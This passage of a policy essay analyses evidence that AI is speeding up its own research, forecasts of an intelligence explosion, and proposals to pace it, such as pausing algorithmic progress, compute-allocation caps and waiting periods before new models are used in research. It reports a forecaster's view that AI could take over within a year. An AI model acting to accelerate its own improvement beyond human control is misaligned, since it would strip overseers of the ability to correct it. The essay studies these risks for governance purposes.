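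The conditions that matter most for the objection have not occurred yet. No leading lab has had to make progress on a fixed stock of hardware, so the record can't show how much software progress depends on methods that help only as training runs grow. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, which Davidson counts as some evidence against that worry. AI also has not taken over the hardest work. METR's staff understood that it could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could happen soon. In models of automation where AI takes over one task at a time, most of the acceleration comes near the end, so both sides would expect two fairly smooth years at this stage.

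### What forecasters expect next

METR's findings surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now think AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before the update, the most bullish of them gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.

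Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that he wants a pause. This is less of a reversal than it seems, since his essay did not claim that the last part of takeoff would be slow. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

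Dwarkesh Patel is less specific about when automation will come. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that AI systems good at machine-learning research will make as much progress in one year as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion. One of his arguments, made in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's report has weakened that argument considerably.

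His main claim holds up better. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point of model improvement must add 15% for an acceleration to sustain itself. If research labour at Anthropic grew tenfold while its models gained 29 points, each point added about 8%, or only about 4% if chips make up half of research effort. The feedback would have to be roughly two to four times stronger to reach 15%, which is a smaller gap than Naam's. However, recent points may have added more than the average, and if that continued, the gap would close.

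Ege Erdil, whose work on computer chess produced one of the lowest estimates of r, is also doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

If the speed-up came mainly from investment, progress should soon slow again. Todd explained that an unusually large increase in training compute brings future abilities forward, and that Anthropic could not keep increasing it at that rate. The same applies to reinforcement learning, which labs could scale up very quickly only while it was a small part of their spending. But METR measured the faster trend through October, half a year after Mythos, and Fable 5.2 was again above trend in November. Todd had doubted that AI was causing the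 early acceleration. He has since extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to a point where Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

Another year of scores should separate these views. On Anthropic's index, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies well over 29 points a year, Naam's view is compatible with a fast but fairly steady rise, and the investment explanation implies a return towards 15. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

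Davidson thinks the evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware "could go either way". He also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that, and he doesn't think the world could handle that pace.

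## If the gap that matters is in software, can it be spent early or held back?

Labs can take some of the easy software gains early, but nobody can tell in advance whether that would make the later takeoff smoother. Governments could probably hold back software progress for a few years, mainly by controlling the chips researchers use. But if chip production continued during the pause and the pause then failed, takeoff would be faster than if there had been no pause.

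### Taking the easy gains early

The software version of Altman's argument is that labs should use AI for research as soon as it helps, while models are weak and chips are fairly scarce. They would then find the easy improvements over several years and leave fewer for the first AI that can do all the research.

Few people have defended the idea in detail. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects a broader version, in which developers get as many capabilities as possible out of existing models so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture argues that if AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is obviously bad, and anyone who wants to do so needs much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

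Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step, is a disputed example. By one account, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew the technique a few years before most researchers did. Once it was public, labs trained models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable. On this account, the delay slowed AI progress, and closing such gaps speeds it up. But the technique may have spread when it did because models had only just become good enough to benefit from it. If so, looking for it earlier would have achieved little, and the same is true of other methods that help only at large scale.

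The definition of r gives a rough idea of how much weak AI could improve software. If AI doubles a lab's research effort, software eventually becomes 2^r times as efficient as it would have been without AI, which is 2.8 times if r is 1.5 and 1.7 times if r is 0.8. To bring forward a hundredfold gain with r at 1.5, AI would have to multiply research effort by about 22. In Tadepalli's model, with plenty of AI labour, AI reaches that multiple when it does about 70% of research tasks at the baseline σ of 0.61, or 95% if σ is near 0. AI that can do that much of the research is no longer weak, so labs would make most of these gains during the takeoff they were trying to smooth.

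Software also differs from hardware in that a developer that uses its spare chips early can't add them later, while a better algorithm lets it run more AI researchers from then on. Under the growth equation, starting with better software speeds up automated research on a given number of chips if r is above 1 and slows it if r is below 1.

The table compares two labs at the moment of full automation. One has already made its software ten times as efficient as the other's. The figures show how fast the more efficient lab's software then improves relative to the other's, using the values of λ and β from the earlier worked example.

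| Chips at the lab with better software | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the other lab | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A tenth as many | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The bottom row is the best case for taking software gains early. Better software lets a lab automate research with fewer chips, and the automated research starts more slowly because many of the easy ideas have already been found. This benefit lasts only while chips stay scarce. A lab whose stock doubled every nine months would make up a tenfold shortage in two and a half years, and a lab that moved chips from serving customers to research could do it much sooner. Scaling hardware early has the opposite effect, because automation then arrives with more chips and less efficient software. A lab therefore can't fully follow both the software and hardware versions of the argument.

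Nobody would know when the software gap was closed, either. Epoch AI can estimate the number of AI chips from sales, but nobody can count undiscovered algorithms. A lab that finds nothing for six months may have run out of improvements, or it may be one idea away from another series of easy gains like those that followed reasoning models in 2024. In practice, labs already use AI for research as soon as it helps, because their competitors do.

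### Pausing algorithmic progress

In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano proposed the opposite, that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also saw very little chance that the transition would look smooth.

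Christiano's case depends on labs being able to stop later. During a software burst, a lab might see its models going wrong and want to hold them back. If its security were weak, China could steal the model or the methods behind it, and then continue while the lab slowed down. So labs should become secure before the burst begins. Mowshowitz describes the pause as lasting until alignment is also ready, so that developers can make such systems do what they intend.

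Theft is a bigger problem for software than for hardware, because someone who steals an algorithm can use it on every chip they own. The weaker part of the proposal is how the pause would end. It is hard to tell when a lab is secure against a determined state, and Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A pause that waited for both security and alignment could last many years.

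A long pause needs a way to check that researchers are obeying it. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this is much harder for algorithms than for hardware. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, and large data centres are hard to hide. The United States might become confident that China was not building new data centres, but it could hardly rule out a secret research programme on chips that inspectors had missed. Carlsmith gives the example of the Soviet Union, which was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years because the Biological Weapons Convention lacked effective verification. Surveillance thorough enough to find all secret AI research would itself be frightening.

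Chips outside an agreement can also do more as algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the chips of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the tenfold annual improvement in Epoch AI's review of software progress, the two projects would catch up in one year and two years, respectively.

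These figures probably overstate how fast a small project would progress, because they assume that it starts with the leader's algorithms and then improves them as fast as the whole field does today. With λ at 0.6, a project with a tenth of the research effort progresses at about a quarter of the speed, so two years becomes nearly nine. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow in a pause that leaves fewer people and chips for research, though automated research could speed it up again.

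Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years if it controls chips and tightens the limits as algorithms improve, but preventing it for decades looks much harder. Restarting AI development is also difficult, because foreign inspectors may need to see a country's methods before approving its next model, and those methods could then leak to secret projects.

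### What a pause would store up

Carlsmith worries that restraint could itself build up overhangs, which would harm a society that had not adapted to the accumulated progress. Their size would depend on what the pause covers.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the effect of pausing software but not hardware. "Plan A" is the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. By Forethought's account, the United States and China agree to pause software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build up hardware. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

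The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the hardware makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the pause if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the pause would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and perhaps a day after one in 2040.

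The fivefold estimate corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The value of 0.6 in the earlier example gives speed-ups of about 16-fold and 250-fold, which are hardly more reassuring. A one-day takeoff is still hard to believe, because each round of improvement needs some minimum time. But a takeoff that shrank from a year to a month would leave governments almost no time to react.

Forethought adds that a software overhang would build up as well. A pause that stopped all research would add little to it, because nobody would be discovering anything. In practice, people would probably keep having ideas they weren't allowed to test, and safety researchers would find some methods that also make AI more capable. A much larger stock of chips would also make more scale-dependent methods worth using.

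Limiting chips as well would avoid most of the speed-up. If the deal collapsed in 2033 with no more hardware than in 2030, an explosion that would have taken a year would still take about a year, apart from the effect of any accumulated ideas. Some people want to go further and destroy existing chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines. Since factories take years to build, the restart would then be slow if the agreement broke down.

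But there are good reasons to want the chips. Forethought accepts that they could help make AI safer, and automated safety research needs hardware, as other AI research does. Destroying legal chips would also increase the relative power of anyone who had hidden some. If a country hid 1% of the world's chips and everyone else then destroyed 90% of theirs, its share would rise to about 9%.

Governments could instead let chip production continue but control what labs do with the chips. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a temporary pause in which labs must use all their computing power to run models for customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results labs must publish. These rules restrain software progress by limiting how labs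 use their hardware, which avoids part of Carlsmith's monitoring problem.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their chips and let independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its computing power for research on capabilities and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

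Larsen and Dean's cap counts chips that run AI researchers as well as chips used for experiments, data preparation and training, so it should slow automated research even if experiments are not a bottleneck. Auditors would have to decide which projects improve capabilities, which is often unclear, but Larsen and Dean think extra checks could keep errors to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat.

A cap like this leaves no chips idle, but it still builds up a stock of hardware that labs could switch back to research. Raising research's share of a lab's chips from 15% to 64% would give it 4.3 times as many research chips, which would speed up automated research about 2.4 times if λ is 0.6. If the lab's total stock had grown 2.5-fold in the meantime, the speed-up would be about fourfold. Both speed-ups are much smaller than those in Forethought's example, mostly because the cap lasts one year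 instead of three or ten. Larsen and Dean regard the extra year as time to set up something more durable.

### Pacing without a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI down but opposes a pause. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI's benefits are great. He also believes developers can build AI safely.

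Amodei's main proposal for software is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. This would delay the feedback from better software to better AI researchers. The AI Futures Project supports the idea but thinks it is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it lasted throughout takeoff.

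A waiting period holds back less progress than a long pause. If the rule ended suddenly, a lab could immediately use its newest model for research, which would put it at most 90 days ahead of where the rule had kept it. With software improving 3.6-fold a year, that is a gain of about 1.4-fold, but if software were doubling every month, it would be eightfold. Chips would also keep arriving in the meantime.

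Delaying a training run postpones dangerous capabilities much less than delaying the research does. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one large training run, with research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is probably because researchers keep finding improvements during the delay, and the lab can use all of them when the run starts. The same problem could affect the voluntary pauses that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Irving would let a lab stop only its frontier training runs, or stop its small-scale capability research as well. Stopping only the training runs is easier to arrange, but it lets a software overhang grow.

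The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If China insisted on racing, the Project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

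Amodei and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree mostly about how much time safety requires and whether a deal with China is possible. Parrack offers some support for a slowdown even without a deal, because America's main advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. On Carlsmith's figures, a rival with a ninth of the chips would need about two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. But as China builds more data centres, the United States would have to keep adding chips during the slowdown to preserve that ratio, and those chips would make takeoff faster if the slowdown failed.
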